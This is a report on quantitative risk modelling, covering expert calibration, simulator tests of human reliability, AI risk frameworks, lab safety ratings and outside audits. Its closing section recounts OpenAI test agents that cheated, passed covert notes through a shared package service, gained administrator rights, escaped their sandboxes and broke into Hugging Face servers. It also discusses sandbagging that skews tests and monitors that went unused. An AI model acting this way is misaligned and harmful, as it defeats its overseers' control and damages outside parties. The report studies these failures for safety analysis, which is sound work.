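Colson and Cooke compared weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, scoring each method by the product of its calibration and information scores. On the same questions used to set the weights, performance weighting scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting. Two of the studies concerned human error. Performance weighting scored about 5 times as high as equal weighting in the study of air traffic controllers and 17 times as high in the study of flight crews. In the flight crew study,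 however, it apparently gave all the weight to one of five experts, based on eight questions.

Weights chosen to do well on certain questions will look good on those questions, so for a fairer test Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of the questions in each study and scored the results on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged over all of them. On this test, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In the larger collection it did so in 42 of 49, and its score was typically 1.6 times that of equal weighting.

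This advantage comes entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, equal weighting was better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting still had the higher combined score, which multiplies calibration by informativeness, because its distributions were much more informative (about twice as informative in the 33 earlier studies). For an analyst estimating the chance of a disaster, equal weighting may be the better choice despite its lower combined score, because missing a high value can be much worse than reporting a wide range.

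Performance weighting also cannot be relied on to beat equal weighting in any one study. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, it scored higher than equal weighting on the questions analysts used to set the weights, but lower on held-out questions, however many questions went into the weights.

Critics of performance weighting have argued that its advantage may disappear on new questions. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the combination on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the analysis to 40.

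Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses of a coin produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight. If the analyst removes a tail in order to score the weighted combination on it, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives tails a probability of only 0.32.

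This example depends on the exactly even split. With eight heads and two tails, the same procedure gives the removed toss a typical probability of 0.61, which makes the weights look better than they are if the coin is fair. Over all possible samples these errors cancel out, so the procedure is a fair test of weights based on nine tosses. Colson and Cooke raise the stronger objection that removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, which makes the results unstable. They also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

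Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each artificial expert had a random mix of the panel's answers. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts had a higher average calibration score than 95 per cent of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts are consistently better than others. This does not refute equal weighting, although Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does. Equal weights can still be the better choice if ten questions are too few to identify the good experts or do not test the skill that the analyst needs.

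### Reactor crews in a simulator

Researchers have tested human reliability analysis (HRA) more directly, by observing the same tasks that analysts had made predictions about. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) reports an experiment at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, in which fourteen licensed crews dealt with a standard and a complicated version of each of two emergencies. In one, a tube burst in a steam generator, where water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply.

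Thirteen teams from industry, regulators and research organizations produced fourteen analyses with a variety of methods. They received detailed descriptions of the scenarios and tasks, but not the crews' results. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions. Some of the results were:

| Task | Complication | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Close off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator wrongly showed the valve closed | 7 of 7 |
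| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry | Two of three level gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | Broken steam line, no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly | Fault in a coolant pump | 2 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the damaged steam generator | None | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry | None | 0 of 10 |
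| Close off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator correctly showed the valve open | 0 of 7 |

Failure here often meant missing a time limit. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a paper on the Norwegian experiment and a later American one, notes that the limits were often stricter than in an ordinary PRA and that many crews completed the task soon afterwards, so the failure rates do not show how often real crews would let an accident happen. They are still a fair test of the predictions, because the teams that made them knew the limits.

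Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the predictions differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about 10 in the scenarios with lost water supply. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so an analyst could not correct the results by choosing a method known to be cautious. The range may have been narrower in the second set because the teams had learned from discussing the results of the first. The tasks were also more alike.

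Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks correctly but hardly distinguished among the five easier ones. Individual analyses often got the order wrong. Some also gave nearly the same probability to every task, with less than a factor of ten between tasks that most crews failed and tasks that every crew completed.

### Too low for hard tasks, too high for second chances

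Many teams gave probabilities that were clearly too low for the hardest tasks. One used ASEP, a simplified method that bases the chance of a wrong diagnosis on the time available. The team assumed that crews would understand the situation once they started the right emergency procedure, and gave them a 0.025 probability of failing to close off the relief valve with the false indicator. All seven crews failed, a result that would have had a chance of about one in 160 billion if 0.025 had been correct.

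The NRC found two main reasons for such errors. Some teams left out diagnosis, as this one did, and others described the crews' difficulties correctly but did not raise the probability to match.

The task with the stuck gauges may have been harder than the failure counts suggest. The procedure told crews to start emergency cooling when the water level in two steam generators fell below 12 per cent, but two gauges were stuck above that level, so the readings could never show this. Of the three crews that acted in time, two did so only because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which met a different condition for starting. The third lowered the pressure in the steam generators slowly, which gave it more time.

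All seven crews that missed the deadline started the cooling within the 25 minutes they had left, one with only a minute to spare. Most analysis teams had predicted a much higher chance of failure, because the standard methods assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the simulator, new information and changing conditions helped the crews recover. The dependence between two errors can be strong when people check their own paperwork, as in Risk_OMT, and weak when signs of trouble at the plant become clearer over time.

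The experiment is a much weaker test of predictions for routine tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the failure probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can all fit the result. Researchers would need about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 0.01. Many of the human error probabilities in a PRA are that small or smaller, so no simulator study of this size can check them.

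### Two teams, one method

Almost every team in the Norwegian experiment used a different method, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by having nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams per method. The teams also visited the American plant whose crews took part and interviewed its trainers, as analysts normally would. There were only four crews, so comparing the teams with each other is more informative than comparing them with the crews.

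The nine teams' predictions for most tasks differed by a factor of 10 to 30. All the teams correctly gave the lowest probability of failure to the easiest task, the standard burst tube, but their estimates for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. As in Norway, many estimates for the hardest tasks were too low. Teams using the same method usually agreed to within a factor of about ten.

The exceptions show how small decisions can change a result. One of the two SPAR-H teams rated the diagnosis of the standard burst tube as easy and used a multiplier of 0.1 for complexity. The other team used 5, so this rating alone made a fiftyfold difference. In another scenario, both teams noticed that a flow reading would mislead the crew. One team counted this as complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 5, and the other counted it as a problem with the controls and displays, which has a maximum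 of 50.

Estimates of time had a similar effect. In one method, which three teams used with some variations, increasing the estimated time for a response from 7 minutes to 9 raised the probability of failure from 0.01 to 1. Two of those teams had estimated 6 and 8.5 minutes for that task.

Interviews did not settle such differences. Two teams using ASEP spoke to trainers at the same plant about the hardest task. One team concluded that the crews' experience would help them, and the other concluded that their training was inadequate. An auditor who grades a company's training after a few interviews could also misjudge it.

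More work did not guarantee better estimates. Two teams used ATHEANA, a method that relies heavily on expert judgement. One spent 250 hours on the analysis and the other 90. Both underestimated the probability of failure on the two hardest tasks, and the team that spent 250 hours gave the lower, less accurate estimates.

Teams sometimes reached the same number for different reasons. In one task, an ASEP team attributed almost all the risk to mistakes in carrying out the action, although the main difficulty was a misleading flow reading. A plant that followed this analysis would have had its operators practise the action when they needed a better display. Forester and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the agreement was accidental.

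### No test of management or culture

Neither Cooke's database nor the simulator studies include a test of how well experts estimate the effect of management or safety culture on failures. The 49 studies include the two on human error but none on either of these topics, and experts' skill on the studies' calibration questions may not carry over to judging how one thing depends on another.

The simulator studies could not test such effects because the researchers varied the emergencies and the instruments but not the organization. All fourteen crews in Norway came from one plant with two reactors, and the four American crews also came from a single plant.

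In the task with the stuck gauges, the researchers found that poor teamwork and careless monitoring were common among the crews that did worst, while stress and experience did not distinguish the crews that succeeded from those that failed. Such findings can suggest variables to include in a model. But the researchers already knew the crews' results when they rated their teamwork, and nobody had predicted how much teamwork would matter.

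In a direct test, researchers could show experts only the audits of several companies, ask them to predict how the companies' crews would differ in performance, and then put the crews through the same scenarios. A cheaper test could use the kinds of data already collected. Before the next safety culture survey of American nuclear plants, researchers could ask experts to predict the ratio of unplanned shutdowns at sites with weak scores to those at sites with strong scores, and to give a 90 per cent interval. Comparing a few dozen such predictions with the results, across several industries, would show whether experts can estimate organizational effects at all.

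### Order, size and absolute probability

A model of an organization can rank factors, for example by placing training above time pressure. It can also estimate the size of their effects, such as a threefold rise in missed checks when training is poor, or give the absolute probability of an accident. The evidence supports these three kinds of claim to very different degrees.

Experts can often rank well-defined tasks roughly by difficulty, especially when the differences are large and the analyst combines many predictions. This gives some reason to trust their rankings of organizational factors if each factor has a concrete meaning, but it doesn't show that those rankings are accurate. Even direct measurements may not give a stable ranking. In the survey of American nuclear plants, the link between training and shutdowns nearly vanished after a year. Expert rankings are useful for deciding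 what to investigate first, where a mistake does little harm.

The evidence for the size of effects is weaker. Analysts' estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, while measured shutdowns and equipment failures differed between nuclear plants by a factor of only about two to six. The errors in judgement could therefore be larger than the effects a model is supposed to represent.

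The errors matter more because they vary between tasks, so they don't cancel out in comparisons. If every probability were ten times too low, an analyst could still calculate correctly that a new policy halves the risk. But in the simulator studies, the teams tended to underestimate the probability of failure much more for the hardest tasks than for the easier ones. An analysis with this bias will understate the benefit of removing the worst conditions. With the relief valve, one indicator's reading made the difference between seven successes and seven failures, but the ASEP team largely missed its importance and would have seen little reason to fix the indicator.

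Estimating the absolute probability of an accident requires accurate probabilities for the individual failures, a correct account of which failures occur together, and a complete list of scenarios. The estimate is most credible when accident records set the overall rate and experts only divide it among conditions, as in the ferry model. For an accident that has never happened, errors in the individual estimates accumulate. Suppose a scenario requires three human errors, and each estimated probability could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors in the estimates are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 54. For a calculated frequency of once in 100,000 years, the true frequency could then be once in 1,900 years or once in 5.4 million years. If all three estimates were too low by a factor of ten, it would be once in 100 years.

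## What AI risk models say about developers

Most of the catastrophes that people fear from AI have never happened, which makes their probabilities especially hard to estimate. Two organizations have published detailed methods for estimating risks from AI. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment has adapted PRA to general-purpose AI systems, and SaferAI has modeled cyberattacks in which the attackers use a language model. Both methods start from what an AI system can do and trace how harm could follow. Neither has a variable for the developer's management or safety culture, but some of the developer's decisions affect the estimates indirectly.

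### PRA for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and a spreadsheet workbook that guides assessors through it. The framework starts from a list of about sixty aspects of an AI system and its surroundings, in four categories: capabilities (such as planning and autonomy), domain knowledge (of risky subjects such as biology), affordances (the access and conditions that let the system act), and impact domains (the parts of society or nature that it could harm). Assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible.

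They then write out scenarios as chains of steps and estimate a probability for each step. A simple version is

p(harmful scenario) = p(capability exists) × p(misuse given capability) × p(harm given misuse).

Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the steps need not be independent. Evidence for each probability can come from tests, theory or expert judgement. For example, if testers who attack a system get past its safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, an assessor can use that result as partial evidence for the probability that a criminal would get past it.

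Assessors choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels, the highest of which starts at 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

Broad probability levels suit a subject with so little data, but some of the examples meant to help assessors choose a level are wrong. Throwing a double six three times in a row is listed as having a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the correct figure is 1 in 46,656. Two poker hands, the straight flush and four of a kind, are swapped.

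Using the highest estimate also makes the result depend on the number of assessors. If their estimates still scatter around the right answer by a typical factor of three, the highest of five will typically be 3.6 times too high, and the highest of ten will be more than five times too high. A developer with a large assessment team could therefore look more dangerous than an otherwise identical developer with a small one.

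### Developers' decisions as properties of the system

*PRA for AI Framework*, the project's online list of aspects, includes six "operational affordances". Three of them (release process, access control and system cybersecurity) resemble lab practices. An assessor can write a scenario in which weak access control lets a criminal use the system, and estimate how likely that scenario is.

Assessors also account for safeguards when they describe the system at the start, including guardrails that the developer has put in place or that they assume exist. If the description mentions a monitor that checks everything the system does, the estimates apply to a system with a working monitor. The chance that staff switch it off to meet a deadline counts only if an assessor thinks to include it in a scenario.

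*The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* recommends a setting called AML-120 for a standard assessment. With this setting, assessors consider individual aspects but score them only as groups. The six operational affordances make up one of the ten groups. The workbook reports the highest risk level in each group, so a developer could greatly improve its access control without changing the group's score if a scenario about the system's speed and scale still has a higher level.

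The risk levels are also too broad to show most effects of management. For harm of the worst severity, level 8 covers every probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If careless practices made such harm ten times as likely, raising its probability from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, the level would stay at 8. A tenfold increase is the default effect of the worst management in API 581 and of the worst grade in BORA.

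Assessors can also ask how pairs of aspects interact, which for ten groups means 45 pairs. This can reveal new scenarios, such as a system that is good at planning and has access to too many tools, but it does not make the probabilities of existing scenarios rise and fall together. A developer that rushes its releases may also neglect its cybersecurity, much as the poor organization behind the small chemical plant neglected all three safeguards, but the workbook lists these problems as separate entries. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using Bayesian networks for groups of related scenarios, and these networks could include a shared cause such as poor organization.

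The developer's conduct can change the estimate as well as the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators, and they warn that badly aligned incentives could significantly reduce the quality of assessors' judgements. In their own comparison of methods, PRA gets the lowest mark for enforcing objectivity. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. An audit could catch a developer that consistently chooses favourable numbers, provided the auditors can see the evidence behind them.

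### Attackers, attempts, steps and damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the SaferAI method, which calculates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step of an attack, and the damage a successful attack does. SaferAI combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios and selected nine to model.

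The following figures are invented. An attack has four steps, such as getting into a company's network and then encrypting its files. Each probability is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 40 | 60 |
| Probability of success at each step | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 |
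| Probability that the whole attack succeeds | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $43 million |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples.

The figures without AI come mainly from past incidents and statistics, and a specialist in the field then reviews the figures. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which shows that he read the estimates critically, but an expert can recognize an implausible number without knowing the right one.

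To estimate the effect of AI, the experts use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They consider a hypothetical model that solves tasks up to a certain difficulty more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at harder ones. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with the model's help. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, and the analysts interpolate between the answers. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine scenarios, using the IDEA protocol, in which each expert makes private estimates before and after a discussion.

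Experts can spend up to a month working part-time on a single scenario, so SaferAI also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds. The model's estimates rose and fell with the difficulty of the tasks, as they should, but its trends and reasoning were close to those of only one of the two groups of human experts. The five roles are also likely to share the model's mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

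### How the estimates combine

A simulation combines the experts' estimates over many runs. Each run draws a value for every factor from the same expert's estimates and calculates the damage. Using one expert per run affects the result because some experts are more pessimistic than others about every step. If one expert gives each of four steps a probability of 0.2 and another gives each 0.6, the attack succeeds with probability 0.0016 according to the first and 0.13 according to the second, which averages 0.066. Averaging the two experts at each step first would give 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.026, less than half as much.

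The simulation does not account for other connections between the factors. For instance, more attackers would probably try an attack that often succeeds, but Murray and colleagues leave this out to keep the calculation manageable. At a given level of AI ability, the success rate might be 2 or 10 per cent and the number of attempts 1,000 or 3,000, with both values of each equally likely. If the two are independent, the expected number of successful attacks is 120, and the worst case of 300 has a probability of one in four. If the higher success rate always comes with the higher number of attempts, the expected number is 160, and the worst case has a probability of one in two.

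Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. Murray and colleagues describe how to represent a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a node with arrows to several steps, but it is unclear whether the cyberattack models contain any such nodes. A printed formula for steps that must all succeed is wrong, because it gives an attack a probability of 1 when none of the steps has happened. The formula for a complete attack, which multiplies the probabilities, is correct.

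The method is weakest for the rarest and worst outcomes. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the result probably understates the risk if a few attacks cause most of the harm. They recommend modelling such extreme cases separately. In the example, if one successful attack in a thousand caused $1 billion in damage, the average would be $1.2 million, six times the figure in the table.

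### Adding the developer to the cyberattack models

None of the four factors describes the AI model's developer. In the example question about malware, the criminals have full access to the model, so the developer's efforts to refuse harmful requests, ban suspicious accounts or prevent theft of the model don't affect the answer.

An analyst could include them by adding the probability that an attacker gets useful help despite the developer's safeguards. In the example above, expected damage is $12 million if no attacker gets help and $43 million if all of them do. If that probability is 0.1, expected damage is $15 million, and if it is 0.5, expected damage is $28 million. According to Murray and colleagues, an earlier framework for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) already combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well a developer's safeguards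 work.

Attackers can choose between developers. If three companies offer equally capable models and each blocks nine attackers in ten, an attacker who tries all three has a probability of 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27 of getting help from at least one, assuming the safeguards fail independently. If a fourth company releases a similar model that anyone can download and run without safeguards, the probability is close to 1, however careful the other three are. A risk model for one developer therefore also needs some information about that developer's competitors.

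### A common cause in the testing

Lab practices fit most clearly into the inputs of the SaferAI method. All the estimates of AI's effect depend on how well a model performs in tests, which may not reveal everything it can do. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging). Wisakanto and colleagues think that tests usually understate what a model can do.

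Murray and colleagues point out that such a failure would make the estimates in all the risk models too low at once. They expect its probability to matter more than any other parameter, but leave it for future work.

In an invented example, nine scenarios each have an expected damage of $10 million a year if the test results are right and $40 million if they are too low. For each scenario, the probability that the results are too low is 0.3. The expected total is $171 million a year whether or not the errors are connected. But if all nine scenarios rely on the same tests, there is a 30 per cent chance that the total is $360 million. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would calculate that chance as 0.3 to the ninth power, or about one in 50,000.

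How thoroughly a developer tests its models is an organizational factor because it depends on staff, time and the pressure to release. Unlike poor maintenance on an oil platform, which makes a leak more likely, poor testing first makes the estimate of the risk too low. It raises the risk itself if the developer then releases a model that it would otherwise have held back or guarded better. An analyst therefore needs two arrows from the testing node, one to the test results and one to the decision to release.

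### Many narrow questions or one broad one

An analyst could also skip the four factors and ask cybersecurity experts directly how much damage a new model is likely to cause in a year. Murray and colleagues give reasons for both approaches. Narrow questions are easier to answer because experts don't have to weigh many influences at once, and the answers show which steps hold attackers back and where better defences would help most. But narrow questions cover only the routes to harm that the analysts thought of, while an expert's overall estimate can allow for others. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer questions about separate steps, so the combined result may not match any attack that could happen.

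The case for the broad question is strongest where people react to each other. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. Companies will then spend more on defence, the easiest victims may already have paid, and governments may intervene if the damage becomes severe. An expert who is asked for the total can account for these reactions, at least roughly, but a model with fixed defences cannot, even if the probability of each step is estimated carefully.

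Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but would give very different estimates of the total damage, at least some of them must disagree with how the analysts combined the steps. The published range of uncertainty will not include that disagreement.

But experts who disagree about the total may be thinking of different targets, such as hospitals or small shops, or may disagree about whether to trust the developer to block criminals. The developer cannot tell from a single total why they disagree or which safeguard to improve, which is a serious drawback if it wants to reduce its risk.

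Whether a model that multiplies several estimates is more accurate than a single direct estimate depends partly on how many it multiplies, because their errors accumulate. If each is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, a product of four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 4 and a product of nine by a factor of 8. A direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of 5 would be less accurate than the product of four but more accurate than the product of nine.

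The analysts can also ask the experts both kinds of question. If the model gives $12 million and the experts' direct estimates are around $60 million, they can ask the experts what the model has left out. The experts should give their direct estimates first, so that the model's result doesn't influence them.

### What this means for organizational nodes

Each node for a developer's conduct adds more uncertain numbers to the risk calculation, so it is worth including only if it captures something the experts' other estimates miss. A node that affects only one step rarely does, because an expert can allow for it when estimating that step. A node that affects several steps or scenarios is more useful, because experts who consider one step at a time cannot express that the steps might all fail together. Examples include the thoroughness of testing and control over who can use a model.

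A node of this kind also shows what the experts think of the developer. If two experts disagree about the total risk because one of them distrusts the company, they can give the same answers about the attackers and different answers about the company. An auditor can then check which of them is right about the company's practices.

If a risk model has a separate node for safeguard failure, the questions to the experts have to change as well. If the analyst asks them to assume that attackers have full access to the AI model, the analyst can multiply their answer by the probability that the safeguards fail. If the analyst tells them only that the AI model is on the market, they will already have allowed for the safeguards they expect, and the separate node would count those safeguards twice.

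## What is known about AI lab practices

To include a developer in a risk model, an analyst needs evidence of how it tests, monitors and secures its AI models, how it staffs that work, and how it makes decisions about the models. Most public evidence is what companies have written about themselves. More recently, outside evaluators have begun working inside two of the leading labs, and in July 2026 one company's own AI models attacked and defeated several of its safeguards.

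### Written policies

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work for SaferAI, the organization behind the cyberattack models in the previous section. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

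Scores were also low on the criteria closest to organizational factors. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. But a low score shows only that a company's framework lacks a commitment. The company may still have a capable risk officer whom the framework doesn't mention. A framework may also describe a risk officer whom everyone in the company ignores.

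A company that adopted the best commitments of all its competitors would score 54 per cent, three times the median, even if its staff went on working as before. Many commitments are also too vague for outsiders to check, because companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in revised frameworks without clearly justifying the change.

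### Outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected public documents, test results and questionnaire answers until 3 June, and sorted them into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts graded each of nine companies in every domain, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

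| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

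The large differences are probably real, but they partly reflect how much each company discloses. Four companies did not return the questionnaire, including all three that failed overall. The small differences are less informative. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. If their grades for one company typically varied by 0.7 points, the average of seven grades would be uncertain by about 0.26 points, almost the whole gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

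Some indicators credit a company for gestures, such as answering the institute's questionnaire or endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so readers can infer little about staffing or time pressure from a good grade in that domain. The four indicators for safety frameworks have the same headings as the four parts of SaferAI's assessment, and both ratings draw on the same documents, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is correct.

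OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. About a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI team saw AI agents reach the internet without permission. The experts could not have known this because OpenAI disclosed it only after the break-in described below.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of evidence for such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff use. A risk analyst could use both kinds of evidence, and the survey resembles the one that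 predicted shutdowns at American nuclear plants. But these are only examples, and the code does not require companies to publish the results.

A company can easily meet the wording of such a duty. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides text that any company may copy. The text is based on the EU code and a California law, SB-53, and includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. METR states that it does not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

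SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks a commitment in its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make fewer of them or word them loosely. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally. Some cited what competitors might do.

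The code and SB-53 also require companies to report serious incidents. The code requires a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and California generally allows fifteen days. These reports go to the authorities, so outside analysts don't see them, but California must publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the EU's rules may not cover the model chiefly responsible for the breach, because OpenAI used it only internally. A company could therefore have a clean public record even if its worst failures involve models it never releases.

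### Evaluators inside the labs

An auditor who can question staff and read internal records is harder to mislead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, the highest that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, at which auditors get more confidential information and assess the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the researchers consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

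They would have auditors review governance and safety culture periodically, investigate new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as system settings. Each finding would expire once its assumptions no longer held. This would suit a risk model better than auditing every two years, as is done at some offshore companies, because an AI developer may release several models in that time.

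In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees', including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

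Two METR publications from November 2026 show what outsiders can learn from deep access. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that experts with access to confidential data disagreed on this point.

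The evidence behind such a judgement may stay secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October announcement describes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of important evidence it could and could not discuss. An analyst can use these conclusions to judge the state of an organizational node, but must trust METR's interpretation.

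In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A lab can still influence what its evaluators find by limiting the scope to its strongest areas, scheduling the visit after a clean-up, or inviting only evaluators known for leniency. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften criticism. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors.

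### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without human direction. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for ways to cheat on the exercises, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

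OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the isolation failed. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that had internet access. Many sandboxes shared a login for it. In May agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May they had found a way to make it fetch material from the internet for them. A month later they gained administrator rights.

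OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, closed the holes it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One shared service was the common cause of failure in two safeguards, which were meant to separate the agents from each other and from the internet.

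The earlier failures had also shaped a model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI trained it in May and June, while agents had a message board and internet access, and the training rewarded some forms of cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorized communication between agents became more common as one of the training runs progressed. Unlike a stuck valve, a weakness in a training environment can make the next model more likely to attack other safeguards.

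OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. Some training runs were also unmonitored when outside researchers began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its techniques for detecting this kind of behaviour.

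An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
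| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that intruders had administrator rights in Artifactory | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed tests two days later |
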